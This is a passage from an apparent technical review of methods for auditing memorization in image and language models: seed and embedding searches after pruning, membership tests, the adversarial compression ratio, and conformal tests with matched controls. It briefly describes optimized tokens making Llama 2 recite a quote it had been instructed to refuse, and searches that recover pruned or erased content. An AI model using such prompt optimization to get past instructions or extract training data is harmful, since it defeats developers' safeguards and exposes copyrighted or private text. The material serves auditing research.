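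Most of the evidence that an image was memorized comes from the penalty on distance from the prior. When Ma and colleagues removed the penalty by fixing λ at 0, the search succeeded on every image from two collections of faces and on nearly every image they tried in Stable Diffusion. With λ fixed at 1, it failed on 92.4% of the faces in one collection and 99.7% in the other. The adaptive version also inverted every face, although ordinary sampling from the standard face models had produced no obvious copies. Success alone is therefore uninformative for these models, and only the score can distinguish one image from another.

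CIFAR-10 is an exception, since more than half of its images failed even without the penalty. Ma and colleagues suggest that the model, with 34 million weights, is too small to memorize everything. But Song and colleagues had reproduced ordinary CIFAR-10 test images accurately with plain DDIM inversion, so seeds for such images exist. The failures are probably due more to limits of this search, or of SSCD on tiny pictures, than to limits on what the model can produce.

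The best support for InvMM comes from an experiment in which the cause of memorization was known. Ma and colleagues trained face models on 2,500 celebrity portraits and varied how many times 250 of them appeared in the training data. Without repeats, none of the 250 turned up in 10,000 random samples. With five copies of each, 65 turned up, and with ten copies, 237 did. InvMM scores for the same images fell as the number of copies rose, so the change in scores came from the training.

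Its ranking of individual faces was rougher. At five repeats, only about 20 of the 65 copied faces were also among the 65 with the lowest scores. Sampling may explain part of the mismatch, because 10,000 draws can miss many memorized faces.

### Testing whether pruning removed an image

A developer who finds memorized images in a finished model can try to remove them by pruning, which means setting selected weights to zero. In the layers that bring the prompt into the image network, the method NeMo switches off neurons that respond unusually strongly to a memorized caption. Wanda, another method, ranks the weights in a different set of layers by their size and the activity that reaches them, then removes the top 1%. Both choose what to remove based on how the model responds to known captions.

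Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Dori*, tested whether pruning had actually removed the memorized images. Their search, DoRI, runs textual inversion on the pruned network to find an embedding that produces the target image from many seeds. It starts from the original caption's embedding and stops after 50 steps.

Kowalczuk and colleagues then generated ten pictures with each embedding and counted an image as replicated if at least one picture had an SSCD score above 0.7.

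| Pruned model | Replicated with the original caption | Replicated after DoRI |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, Wanda | 0% | 72% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0, NeMo | 6% | 100% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0, Wanda | 0% | 53% |

After NeMo pruned Stable Diffusion 1.4, a single step of adjusting the embedding brought back 73% of the memorized images. Pruning had mostly broken the link between a caption and its image, but a slightly different embedding could still produce the image.

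The search can start far from the caption's embedding. For one memorized image, Kowalczuk and colleagues started from 100 random embeddings, and all 100 searches succeeded within 50 steps while staying close to their starting points. The resulting embeddings produced very different activity inside the network. The weights selected with NeMo and Wanda for two embeddings of the same image overlapped about as little as those selected for two different images. Removing the weights that one caption depends on therefore leaves many other embeddings that can still produce the image.

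These results don't show that a person typing prompts could recover the images. A search over real tokens, using a method designed to revive erased concepts, found no prompt that recovered them after pruning. DoRI needs the model's weights and feeds in embeddings directly. Pruning may therefore be enough for a company that offers only a prompt box, but it isn't enough for a developer who publishes the weights.

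### What a limit on search steps means

DoRI adjusts 59,136 numbers to control a code of 16,384, so one would expect a long enough search to produce any picture. Kowalczuk and colleagues confirmed this with 100 photographs from COCO, a collection of captioned everyday scenes, none of which Stable Diffusion 1.4 had memorized. After 1,000 steps, every one of them came out as a near copy. The case against pruning therefore depends on how quickly the search succeeds:

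| Target | Steps needed |
|---|---|
| Memorized images | About 10 or fewer |
| Pictures the model itself generated from ordinary captions | About 200 |
| Ordinary photographs | About 500 |
| Ordinary photographs, embedding length at most 280 | About 2,000 |
| Ordinary photographs, embedding length at most 220 | About 10,000 |

Within the 50 steps they allowed, at most 2% of non-memorized images came out as copies (their text gives 2%, their main table 0%).

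The last two rows of the table come from an attempt to exclude false copies by requiring embeddings of typical length. Real captions have embeddings with a length of about 250, and searches over real tokens could only reach lengths between 220 and 280. Long searches for ordinary photographs normally drove the length far higher. Capping the length only slowed these searches down, so an embedding of realistic length can still produce a false copy.

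A limit of 50 steps is meaningful only for a particular setup, because the number of steps a search needs depends on the step size, the optimizer, the starting point and any restriction on the embedding, as the jump from 500 to 2,000 shows. An auditor who changes any of these settings has to run the controls again and choose a new limit. The limit also doesn't strictly control how much of the target the search can write into the embedding, since a single step can change all 59,136 numbers.

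In this experiment, though, the exact limit hardly matters for images that the model copies whole, since any value between about 50 and 200 would have separated them from the others. The model's own pictures are a useful control because Stable Diffusion can certainly draw them. They still took far longer than the memorized images, so the ability to draw a picture isn't enough for DoRI to succeed quickly. DoRI needs an embedding that leads to the same picture from nearly all seeds, while an ordinary generated picture comes from one seed.

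Memorized images may be easier to recover for some other reason, such as plain backgrounds. *MemBench* (2024), which collected 3,000 memorized prompts for Stable Diffusion, found that the model copies pictures of shirts and rugs currently on sale, and product pictures are often simpler than everyday scenes. Kowalczuk and colleagues partly addressed this objection by retraining all the model's weights to produce similar but different pictures from the embeddings DoRI had found. The same search on the same images then succeeded in only 2% of cases. If simplicity had explained the quick successes, the images should still have been easy to recover. However, the retraining targeted this search, so the model may partly have learned to resist it.

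A failed search within the step limit is harder to interpret than a successful one. After pruning with Wanda, 28% of the images did not reappear within 50 steps. Wanda may have removed them, or they may have needed 100 steps. Allowing 1,000 steps wouldn't resolve this, because a search that long can also produce images the model never memorized. An auditor can report how many steps each target took, next to the same figures for the controls, instead of giving a yes-or-no answer.

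The separation is also weaker for partial copies, where the model repeats an object or a layout but varies the rest. When Kowalczuk and colleagues compared only the foreground of each picture, DoRI recovered 35% of partly memorized images after NeMo and 24% after Wanda, but also 7% of non-memorized ones.

These findings also complicate a result from InvMM. When Ma and colleagues have no caption, they search for a prompt too, giving each of 75 positions a weighted mixture of all 49,408 tokens in the vocabulary. The mixtures work much better than real words. With the settings they chose, replacing each mixture with a single token gave completely unrelated pictures. InvMM's score counts only the seeds, so it leaves out anything the search puts into the mixtures.

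In a separate test, Ma and colleagues used ordinary seeds and optimized only the prompt, for 500 steps. This reproduced two often-repeated training images that their own captions had failed to trigger, and they concluded that captions can miss memorized images. They may be right, but DoRI also begins to reproduce arbitrary photographs at about 500 steps. Their search is more restricted than DoRI's, because it mixes real tokens while DoRI optimizes embeddings freely. Supporting their conclusion would still require running the same prompt search on similar images that were not in the training data.

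### Disturbing the reconstruction

Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Image-Level Memorization Detection via Inversion-Based Inference Perturbation*, need no caption and do not try to reproduce the target perfectly. They noticed that if they replaced a memorized prompt with a meaningless one partway through generation, the final picture changed more than it did for an ordinary prompt. Their test creates the same situation for an image without a known prompt:

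1. Invert the image with DDIM and an empty prompt, but only for 20 of the 50 steps. The resulting code is noisy but still holds the main content of the image.
2. Take a random prompt and adjust its embedding until the network predicts almost the same noise with it as with an empty prompt, while keeping the embedding close to the empty one.
3. Generate from the noisy code with the adjusted embedding and the usual guidance scale of 7.5.
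4. Add up the absolute differences between the new code and the original one.

Ordinary images come back nearly intact, while memorized ones come back with altered textures and colours. Thus a larger reconstruction error indicates memorization, the reverse of what one would expect from a simple comparison of errors. Jiang and colleagues also compute a second score, the average difference between the noise predictions with and without the adjusted prompt:

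average over t of ‖ε̂(z_t, t, C) − ε̂(z_t, t, ∅)‖

Earlier work found that this difference was large for memorized prompts. Here it stayed large for memorized images even though the prompt was unrelated to them.

Jiang and colleagues compared 152 images memorized by Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 1,200 of its other training images. The distance between codes gave an AUC of 0.999 and caught 98.7% of the memorized images at a 1% false positive rate. Ordinary DDIM inversion and regeneration, at the same guidance scale, gave an AUC of 0.938 but caught 38.8%. Stopping the inversion early raised this to 79.6%, and adding the adjusted prompt raised it to 98.7%. When the images were first flipped, rotated or recoloured, the full method still caught 82.2%.

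These figures describe an easy version of the task. The memorized images all had SSCD scores above 0.7 and the others scored below 0.15, so the test left out images in between. When Jiang and colleagues lowered the threshold for a memorized image to 0.4, which added many partial copies, the share detected at 1% FPR fell to 68.9%.

The test may also respond to differences between the two groups of images that are unrelated to memorization. Jiang and colleagues did not match the groups for detail or subject, and they present the link between memorization and larger changes mainly as an observed pattern. A stronger control would run the same 152 images through a model that had not memorized them. If they still changed more than other images, the difference would be due to the images themselves rather than memorization.

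### Why membership is a different question

A membership test looks for any sign that the model trained on an image, however faint. Rao and colleagues compare four such tests. The simplest uses the training loss, on the assumption that the network predicts noise better for images it has trained on. The other three avoid random noise:

- SimA gives the network the clean code as if it were a noisy one from step t, and measures the size of the noise it predicts, ‖ε̂(z_0, t)‖.
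- SecMI uses a piece of DDIM inversion. It inverts the image to step t, goes one step further and one step back, and measures how far it lands from where it was.
- PIA has the network predict noise for the clean code, mixes that predicted noise in up to step t, has the network predict again, and compares the two predictions.

In each case, a smaller number suggests that the image was in the training set.

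A perfect membership test would flag every training image, so it could not separate memorized images from ordinary training images. Jiang and colleagues found that SecMI, a membership test, barely separated the two in Stable Diffusion 1.4, with an AUC of 0.584. But SecMI did no better at separating memorized training images from images outside the training set (AUC 0.557), which a good membership test should do. That low score must reflect SecMI's weakness in this setting, where it had no captions.

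Rao and colleagues report much better results, but on models they trained or fine-tuned themselves on comparatively small datasets. After 100,000 steps of fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.4 on photographs from COCO, SecMI reached an AUC of 0.914 and identified 39.2% of the training images at a 1% false positive rate. On a model trained from scratch on ImageNet, which is much more varied, it identified only 3.7%. Results from heavy fine-tuning on a few thousand pictures are therefore weak evidence of how well an ordinary training image can be identified in the original Stable Diffusion.

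Ma and colleagues found the opposite case, a model reproducing images it had never trained on. They used a face model trained on 6,000 portraits and compared 600 of those portraits with 250 faces from a different collection. InvMM gave some of the outside faces lower scores than some training faces, and the model reproduced those outside faces almost exactly from the seeds InvMM found. Ma and colleagues describe these faces as more memorized than some training images, but if memorization means storing a training example, a model can't memorize a face it never trained on. Many seeds may produce images close to a face simply because the face is typical or plain. A low InvMM score therefore needs matched controls, just as a low reconstruction error does.

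### Uneven traces in the compressed code

Membership tests on Stable Diffusion usually treat every number in an image's code alike. Rao and colleagues show that this hides part of the signal, because the decoder amplifies some numbers far more than others. They measure the influence of the i-th number in a code z on the decoded picture x by

influence_i = ‖∂x / ∂z_i‖²

which is large if a small change in that number alters many pixels or alters a few strongly. When they ignored the 40% of numbers with the least influence, all four tests improved on all six datasets:

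| Test and data | TPR at 1% FPR, whole code | TPR at 1% FPR, influential 60% |
|---|---|---|
| SimA, Pokémon drawings | 20.4% | 52.0% |
| SimA, COCO | 29.8% | 49.4% |
| SecMI, COCO | 39.2% | 50.4% |
| SecMI, ImageNet | 3.7% | 7.5% |
| SimA, Flickr photographs | 2.6% | 3.5% |

Dropping a random 40% instead usually made SimA slightly worse, so the improvement came from choosing which numbers to drop. Rao and colleagues reported each test at the noise level where it worked best, so all the percentages are somewhat optimistic, though this applies to both columns.

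The unevenness extends to whole images. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the image with respect to its code, then √det(JᵀJ) measures how much the decoder stretches the space around that code. Rao and colleagues approximated this quantity and used it to divide the images into four groups. Membership in the training set was easier to detect where the decoder stretched more. The gap was wide for CIFAR-10 and narrow for celebrity faces, where the amount of stretching varies little between images.

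On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the stretching was strongest for images with a lot of fine detail (correlations of 0.72 and 0.64). Detailed images are usually harder to reconstruct, but in these models they left clearer traces of training. An auditor who expected the best-reconstructed images to be the most exposed could therefore check the wrong images.

Rao and colleagues use success at membership inference to measure memorization, and conclude that memorization is uneven across the code. Strictly, they have shown this only for traces of membership. Their result does not settle whether InvMM or DoRI would also improve by concentrating on the influential numbers, but estimating the influence takes little compute. It requires about eight backward passes through the decoder and does not involve the diffusion network.

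### How far the results extend to newer models

Most of this evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, released in 2022. Researchers still use it because its memorized prompts and their training images are public. Later models are trained on more carefully filtered data with fewer duplicates, so there are fewer copies to find and a test is harder to check.

The tests also work on closely related models. At a 1% false positive rate, Jiang and colleagues' method detected 87.4% of the 190 memorized images they collected for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 97.4% of the 78 they collected for version 2.1. When partial copies were also counted as memorized, the detection rate for version 2.1 dropped to 48.9%. *MemBench* found that Stable Diffusion 2 still copies training images, though less than its predecessor, even after its developers removed duplicates from the data.

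The drop may have other causes besides fewer duplicates. Kim and No trace much of the copying in version 1.4 to how it handles short prompts. Its text encoder always outputs 77 vectors and fills the unused positions by repeating the token that marks the end of the text. The vector for that token summarizes the whole prompt, so a short prompt gives the image network dozens of near-identical summaries. All the memorized prompts reported earlier had fewer than 40 tokens.

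When Kim and No blanked out the vectors for the caption's words, the pictures stayed fairly similar to the originals, with an average SSCD score of 0.42. When they kept the words and blanked out the summaries, the score fell to 0.04. Exact copying largely disappeared in version 2.1, which no longer fills the empty positions this way. But its training data had also changed, so comparing the versions can't separate the effects of the two changes. Still, if the repeated summaries matter as much as Kim and No think, results from version 1.4 may not carry over to models with other text encoders.

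Flow-based models also need different membership tests. *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) derives one from the rectified-flow training objective, on the grounds that research on diffusion models does not extend to flow matching. Kim and No write that nobody has yet systematically examined Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX for memorization. *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (November 2026) still lists benchmarks for newer models as future work.

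Few memorized images are known for commercial models. *GenAI Confessions* (2025), which tests whether an image was in a model's training data without access to the model's weights, uses ten images that Midjourney 6 appears to have memorized. It pairs each with a control that another image generator made from the same caption. The training images are real and the controls are synthetic, so a test could succeed just by telling real images from generated ones.

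Auditors can make up for the shortage of known cases by creating some. *Steering Away from Memorization* (2026) fine-tuned SDXL on 51 image–caption pairs from Webster's list until it memorized them. The repeated portraits in the experiments by Ma and colleagues serve the same purpose. The auditor knows that the model has stored these planted images and can run the same search on a copy of the model from before the planting, which provides a very close control. However, a model may store 51 images from a short round of fine-tuning differently from images in its original training data, so a search that finds every planted image could still miss older ones.

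## Finding memorized text

A language model assigns an exact probability to any passage after any prompt, so an auditor looking for memorized text doesn't have to estimate how many random draws would produce a passage. But the auditor still has to choose the prompt, and the prompt itself can reveal the passage.

Most tests for memorization prompt the model with the words that come just before the passage. For example, an auditor might type in 50 tokens of a novel and check whether the model continues with the next 50. In *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024) argue that developers can defeat this kind of test too easily. When they instructed the chat version of Llama 2 not to give famous quotes, it refused a request for one, but it recited the quote once they added a few optimized tokens to the request. An instruction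 doesn't change a model's weights, so they think it shouldn't change whether a text counts as memorized.

### The adversarial compression ratio

Their own test looks for the shortest prompt that makes the model produce a text exactly. The adversarial compression ratio (ACR) of a text y in a model M is

ACR(M, y) = |y| / |x*|

where |y| is the number of tokens in the text and |x*| is the number in the shortest prompt from which greedy decoding gives y. They call a text from the training data memorized if its ratio is above 1, meaning that the prompt is shorter than the text. One of their examples is the line "To be or not to be, that is the question", which has 12 tokens. A prompt of 4 tokens produced it, for a ratio of 12 / 4 = 3. Their reasoning is that the weights must supply whatever so short a prompt leaves out.

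There are too many possible prompts to try them all, so the method runs GCG, the gradient-guided search described earlier, at different prompt lengths. It starts with five random tokens, then removes one token after each success and adds five after each failure. The search may miss a shorter prompt, so the measured ratio can be too low but not too high. On models with fewer than 7 billion weights, searching for a prompt for one text took between a few minutes and about ten hours on a single graphics processor.

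Most of the experiments used Pythia, a family of open models whose training data is public. For Pythia-1.4B, 47% of 100 famous quotes had ratios above 1, and the average ratio was 1.17. The search never found a prompt shorter than the text itself for any of 100 random token strings, or for sentences from news articles published after the models were trained. Schwarzschild and colleagues took this as a sign that the method is robust against false positives.

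The result for the random strings was almost guaranteed, whatever the model had learned. Each prompt leads to only one output under greedy decoding, and with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens there are about 50,000 times as many strings of a given length as there are shorter prompts. So at most about one random string in 50,000 can have a ratio above 1. The news sentences are a real test, but they tend to contain names and figures, which makes them harder to predict than a general remark about life.

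Paraphrases of the same quotes, written by ChatGPT, are a closer comparison. Their average ratio was 0.68, and 11% had ratios above 1. Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude from the drop that their test measures memory of exact wording. But if the paraphrases were not in the training data, the test wrongly flagged 11% of them as memorized, nearly a quarter of the rate for the real quotes. Some paraphrases may have been so close to the original quotes that memorizing the originals helped the model reproduce them.

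They proposed the ratio for use in disputes over training data. A court can follow a comparison of two lengths more easily than a probability calculation, and the test doesn't require the developer to disclose what it trained on. The ratio also distinguishes passages the model memorized from those that were merely in its training data. They think the law may treat the two differently, much as a comedian does nothing wrong by studying recordings of great performers but steals by repeating their jokes. They left regulators and litigators to choose the threshold. A stricter option is the ratio that an ordinary compression program achieves on the same passage, which far fewer passages exceed.

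Researchers can also use the ratio to check whether a developer has removed text from a model. Schwarzschild and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Phi-1.5, on 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors, then reversed the training for 5% of them. After 16 steps, the model could no longer complete any of those answers exactly, but the search could still find short prompts that made it produce a considerable share of them.

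### A quotation from after the training data

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, tried the search with two quotations on Llama 2 13B, which Meta released in 2023. The first was the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take", which the model had probably seen many times. The second was a remark about facing the worst possible scenario, which the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals. Both had ratios above 1. Gretzky's line has 17 tokens and needed a prompt of 14, for a ratio of 1.21. Brunson's remark has 23 tokens and needed a prompt of 22, for a ratio of 1.05.

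The prompt for Brunson's remark is mostly gibberish, but it includes "allowed", "worst", "THEN go do about" and "possible scenario", all from the remark. The search allows such reuse because the ratio counts the prompt's tokens regardless of what they are. Even the 4-token prompt for the line from *Hamlet* contains "TOBE", but the prompt for Gretzky's line reuses none of its main words.

A prompt can also encode much of the target without sharing any words with it. Choosing one token from Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 takes about 15 bits, so 22 freely chosen tokens can hold about 330 bits. An English sentence is far more predictable than freely chosen tokens, so it takes fewer bits to encode. If Brunson's remark took an average of 5 bits per token given the model's predictions, its 23 tokens would take only 115 bits. A prompt one token shorter than the text could then hold nearly three times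 as much information.

The counterexample doesn't quite meet the original definition of success. Cooper and colleagues found that in 11 of 16 runs, prompts accepted by the published code didn't make the model reproduce the target in actual use. They therefore accepted any prompt that gave the target a geometric mean probability of at least 0.9 per token. For the 23-token remark, this guarantees only about a 9% chance that sampling produces the whole remark, and it doesn't guarantee that greedy decoding will. A single remark with a ratio barely above 1 also can't show how often the test goes wrong.

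Schwarzschild and colleagues ran their controls only on Pythia, while their results on unlearning came from Llama 2 and Phi-1.5. Running the search on Phi-1.5 before it was trained on the invented authors would have shown how many of the answers could be compressed even though the model hadn't learned them. Cooper and colleagues don't dispute that Llama 2 may have memorized Gretzky's line, but they object that a compression ratio above 1 isn't enough to show it.

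### Prompts that supply the answer

The extreme case is a prompt that contains the text and asks the model to repeat it. Cooper and colleagues gave such prompts to OLMo 2 32B Instruct, an open model with public training data. The prompts contained the openings of 3,000 Wikipedia entries from the training data and 3,000 later entries. The model repeated 70.1% of the first group exactly and 70.6% of the second. An auditor who tested only the first group could have reported that the model had memorized 70% of it.

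The compression search shows that restricting prompts to a few tokens doesn't solve the problem. Cooper and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, penalizing overlap by dividing the length of the text by |x*| + λo, where o is the number of the target's tokens that the prompt reuses and λ is the penalty for each. With λ = 0.5 and ten reused tokens, Brunson's ratio would fall from 1.05 to 23 / 27 = 0.85, while Gretzky's would stay at 1.21.

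Kassem, Mahmoud and colleagues (2024), in *Alpaca Against Vicuna*, build a penalty into a different search, in which one language model writes readable instructions for another. The search keeps the instruction with the highest value of

α · overlap(output, target) − (1 − α) · overlap(prompt, target)

where α sets the balance between the two aims. On models trained to follow instructions, this drew out 23.7% more overlap with training text than prompting with the original opening did. But the penalty catches only literal overlap. A prompt could still translate the passage or describe it closely.

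A recent argument over copyrighted books centres on close descriptions of the text. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models can reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. The researchers divided each book into passages of a few hundred words and prompted the model with a summary of each passage that was about half as long and followed the same order. They generated 100 versions of every passage and counted any run of five or more words that matched the book, unless it also appeared in the prompt.

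Cooper (2026) objects in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that the model may be recombining the summary's own words. If a summary says that Frodo and his companion Sam decided late one night to go down to the marsh, a capable model could easily write "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh" without having seen the book. For 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the reported coverage was between 20% and 51%, although no output matched its passage for more than 20 words in a row.

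Cooper accepts the longest matches, of hundreds of words, as genuine. But Cooper thinks the same procedure should also have been run on books published after the models' training, to show how much coverage the summaries produce by themselves. Cooper wrote the critique after prospective plaintiffs asked about citing the results in court.

### Ranking a text among matched controls

Cooper and colleagues turn that kind of comparison into a formal test. Hints in the prompt, instructions to repeat and ordinary predictability all make a text easier to produce whether or not the model trained on it. If an auditor treats comparable unseen texts in exactly the same way, their scores should rise too. The test has four steps:

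1. Fix the model, the rule for choosing prompts, the score and the acceptable false-positive rate α before looking at any results. A higher score means that the model produces the text more easily.
2. Collect N matched controls by the same rule as the suspected text, so that they have the same kind of source, format and length.
3. Score the suspected text and the controls, and compute p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the suspected text) / (N + 1).
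4. Claim memorization only if p is at most α.

This is a conformal test, which uses only the ranking of the scores and makes no assumption about how they are distributed.

Suppose an auditor uses the compression ratio as the score, sets α to 0.05, and wants to test Gretzky's line. As controls, the auditor collects 19 remarks that athletes made in 2026, including Brunson's. If Brunson's 1.05 is the highest ratio of the 19, none of them reaches Gretzky's 1.21, so p = (1 + 0) / 20 = 0.05 and the auditor can claim memorization. If two of the remarks had reached 1.21, p would be 3 / 20 = 0.15 and the auditor could not claim memorization. The threshold is now the highest ratio among the controls instead of 1. With more controls, the suspected text has to exceed the K-th highest score, where K is α(N + 1) rounded down.

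If the model had not been trained on the suspected text, and the auditor had chosen that text in the same way as the controls, then by symmetry it would be equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the ranking. Its chance of landing in the top K would be K / (N + 1), which is at most α. The suspected text is ranked below any control it ties with, so ties can only lower this chance.

With 19 controls, p can never fall below 0.05. For a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the auditor needs at least 999 controls. If each compression search took ten hours, running them all on one machine would take more than a year, so the test is better suited to scores that need little computation, such as the probability of a passage after a given prompt.

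The guarantee also holds only on average over the sets of controls the auditor might have drawn. With 5,000 controls and a target of 0.1%, the true false-positive rate exceeds 0.1% for about 44% of possible sets, though it exceeds 0.18% for only 5% of them. The guarantee applies to each text separately, so an auditor who tests 5,000 unseen texts at that setting should expect about five false alarms.

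### Short and long passages from Wikipedia

Cooper and colleagues applied the test to the base version of OLMo 2 32B. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, all in the training data, and 5,000 controls from entries dated 2024. For each passage, they gave the model 50 tokens and checked whether greedy decoding exactly reproduced the next 10 or the next 50.

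| Length of continuation | Training passages reproduced | False-positive rate, from the controls | Second as a share of first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | 24% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | 5% |

The model thus reproduced unseen 10-token passages about 24% as often as training ones. Without controls, the whole 7.54% would have looked like memorization, although predictability could account for about a quarter of it. With 50 tokens, which Cooper describes as the usual minimum in the field, the model matched only one control, which contained older text.

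They also used a finer score, the probability that random sampling would produce the continuation. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a 10-token continuation needed a probability above 0.95 to count as memorized, because the model could predict so many of the controls. A 50-token continuation needed only about 9 in a million. After subtracting the false-positive rate, the test found memorization in 1.06% of the short continuations and 2.64% of the long ones, even though the long ones gave fewer exact matches.

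Twelve of the 5,000 control entries from 2024 contained text from before the end of training. Such text tends to score high, which raises the threshold, so the test identifies too few passages as memorized. At the strictest setting, removing the twelve entries raised the share of passages identified as memorized from 0.44% to 3.06%.

Liu et al. and Morris et al. argued in 2025 that extraction is unreliable evidence, because models can complete passages they never trained on. Cooper et al. reply that neither group had removed near-copies of training text from the passages it treated as unseen.

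### Four books in Llama 3.1

Because a lawsuit usually concerns a particular book rather than a random sample, Cooper and colleagues matched each of four books in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B with a newer book by the same author. They moved a window through every book, prompting the model with 50 tokens at each position and computing the probability of the next 50. They then removed passages that quoted older work, such as the lines from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" in *Sunrise on the Reaping*, and set the threshold for memorization at the highest remaining probability in the newer book, rounded up to a power of ten.

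| Book in the training data | Newer book | Threshold | Share of the older book above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10⁻²⁴ | Almost none |

The thresholds are very low because each is a product of 50 probabilities. A total of 10⁻²¹ corresponds to an average of about 0.38 per token, and 10⁻²⁷ to about 0.29. The most predictable passage that Dan Brown wrote for his new thriller averaged at most about 0.38 per token.

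This comparison has no guaranteed false-positive rate, because the windows overlap and the controls all come from one book. Another new book by the same author might contain a more predictable passage. But the main result doesn't depend on borderline cases. With thresholds 100,000 times as high, the shares for the first three books were still 55.6%, 46.4% and 28.4%.

Most of this text would never appear in normal use. Someone would have to sample about 3 × 10²¹ times to have a 95% chance of seeing a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹. At a thousand samples per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Sampling would recover 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage. Cooper and colleagues therefore want to reserve the term "extractable memorization" for text that both passes the matched comparison and appears within a realistic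 number of attempts.

Whether the remaining passages make the model a copy of the book is a legal question. According to Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, copyright law has never had to settle whether stored information is itself a copy of a work when it may or may not lead to similar output. Lemley has represented defendants in some of the lawsuits the paper discusses.

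### When the test fails or has no good controls

A text that fails the test may still be stored in the model. *Killer Instinct* was in the training data, but these prompts and this score gave almost no sign of it. A different prompt might give stronger evidence.

Cooper and colleagues count near-copies as the same text, so the test can show that the model trained on a passage or something very close to it, but not where the passage came from. The model might have learned a paragraph of a novel from a review that quoted it. In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) found that membership tests also often flag close neighbours of training items as training items. They warn that a company accused of misusing data could point to such errors to discredit the auditor in court.

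Finding good controls is often the hardest part. Arthur Conan Doyle will never write another Sherlock Holmes story, so an auditor has to use other mysteries as controls, and the claim holds only in comparison with those. Newer texts may mention people and events unknown to the model, which makes them harder to predict. The threshold is then too low, and the test flags too many older texts. Famous quotes are particularly hard to match with controls because people repeat a remark partly for its wording, and a random remark from 2026 has not gone through the same selection.

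An auditor could instead compare different models on the same text. In the likelihood-ratio attack by Carlini and colleagues, the auditor trains many models with the text and many without it, then checks which group the audited model resembles. Few auditors could afford to do this for a large language model.

Publishers can also prepare controls in advance. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) argues that data owners must show a low false-positive rate to convince a judge. One sound way is to plant random text, known as a canary. For example, a publisher could generate 1,000 random strings, pick one at random and insert it in an article. If a model later assigns that string a higher probability than any of the other 999, this would happen by chance only 1 time in 1,000. The unused strings are perfectly matched controls because the publisher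 chose among them at random, but the method can't help with text that is already public. The paper also accepts data extraction as sound evidence. The OLMo 2 results support that for 50-token passages but not for 10-token ones.

### The same test for images

The ranking argument doesn't depend on the kind of data, so an auditor could combine it with the image searches in the previous section. The auditor could rank images by the number of steps DoRI needs or by their InvMM score, with lower values ranking higher in both cases. The auditor would fix the step size, starting point and stopping rule, then run the same search on the suspected image and the controls.

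In Kowalczuk and colleagues' experiments, DoRI reached memorized images far sooner than ordinary photographs. If a suspected image took 10 steps and each of their 100 photographs took more, p would be 1 / 101, or just under 1%. But those photographs showed everyday scenes, which are poor controls for a product picture on a plain background. For a picture of a shirt, an auditor could use as controls pictures of other shirts that the same shop published after the model's training, with similar backgrounds and compressed file sizes.

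A photographer could compare the published picture with unpublished ones from the same session, which share the subject, the light and the camera. The photographer would have to exclude frames almost identical to the published one, because the model has in effect been trained on them. The published picture may also differ from the rest in some way that led the photographer to choose it.

Ma and colleagues compared memorized images with 50 random training images as controls. This comparison can show that the model stored an image more heavily than usual, but not that it trained on the image at all. With 50 controls, the p-value also can't be below 1/51, or about 2%. Adding controls takes more computation for images than for text, because each control image needs its own search.

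## Testing whether erased concepts are gone from image models

Researchers call the removal of a whole concept from an image model, such as a painter's style or a celebrity's face, concept erasure. Retraining the model without the unwanted pictures would cost too much, so developers usually fine-tune the finished model until the concept's name no longer yields its images. In ESD, a widely tested method, the training moves the network's noise prediction for the forbidden prompt C towards

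ε̂(z_t, t, ∅) − η · (ε̂(z_t, t, C) − ε̂(z_t, t, ∅))

The original model supplies every prediction in this formula, and η sets the strength. The word "church" then steers a picture away from churches. Other methods rewrite the layers through which the prompt enters the image network, or retrain the text encoder. Most of these methods change how the model responds to a word, so it may still be able to draw the thing the word names. DoRI looked for individual training images after pruning, while the audits below look for any picture of the concept.

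### Inverting pictures of the concept

Rusanovsky and colleagues hypothesized that if a model has lost a concept, no likely seed should produce a good picture of it. They tested nine erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with six concepts: nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches, garbage trucks, parachutes and tench, a fish. Not every method covered every concept, which left 42 combinations. For each picture of an erased concept, they ran ReNoise on the erased model, with the picture's caption as the prompt, to recover a seed, and then regenerated the picture from that seed.

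The average PSNR was above 25 decibels for all 42 combinations, ranging from 27.3 for Van Gogh to 34.3 for nudity. Automatic classifiers recognized the concept in 76% to 100% of the reconstructions.

To measure how likely the seeds were, they gave each one a score, its Gaussian log-likelihood with the sign reversed, so a lower score means a likelier seed. They scored the seeds of the concept pictures, the seeds of ordinary photographs from COCO, and fresh Gaussian noise. They then compared these groups using the earth mover's distance, which measures how far one set of scores has to move to match another. Their relative distance is

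distance(concept seeds, noise) / distance(reference seeds, noise)

A value near 1 means the erased concept's seeds are about as likely as those of ordinary photographs. A successful erasure should give a much higher value, such as the 43 in their illustration. The highest value they found was 2.49, for parachutes after ESD (their table gives 2.43). They concluded that the models had not forgotten the concepts.

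### The shuffled church

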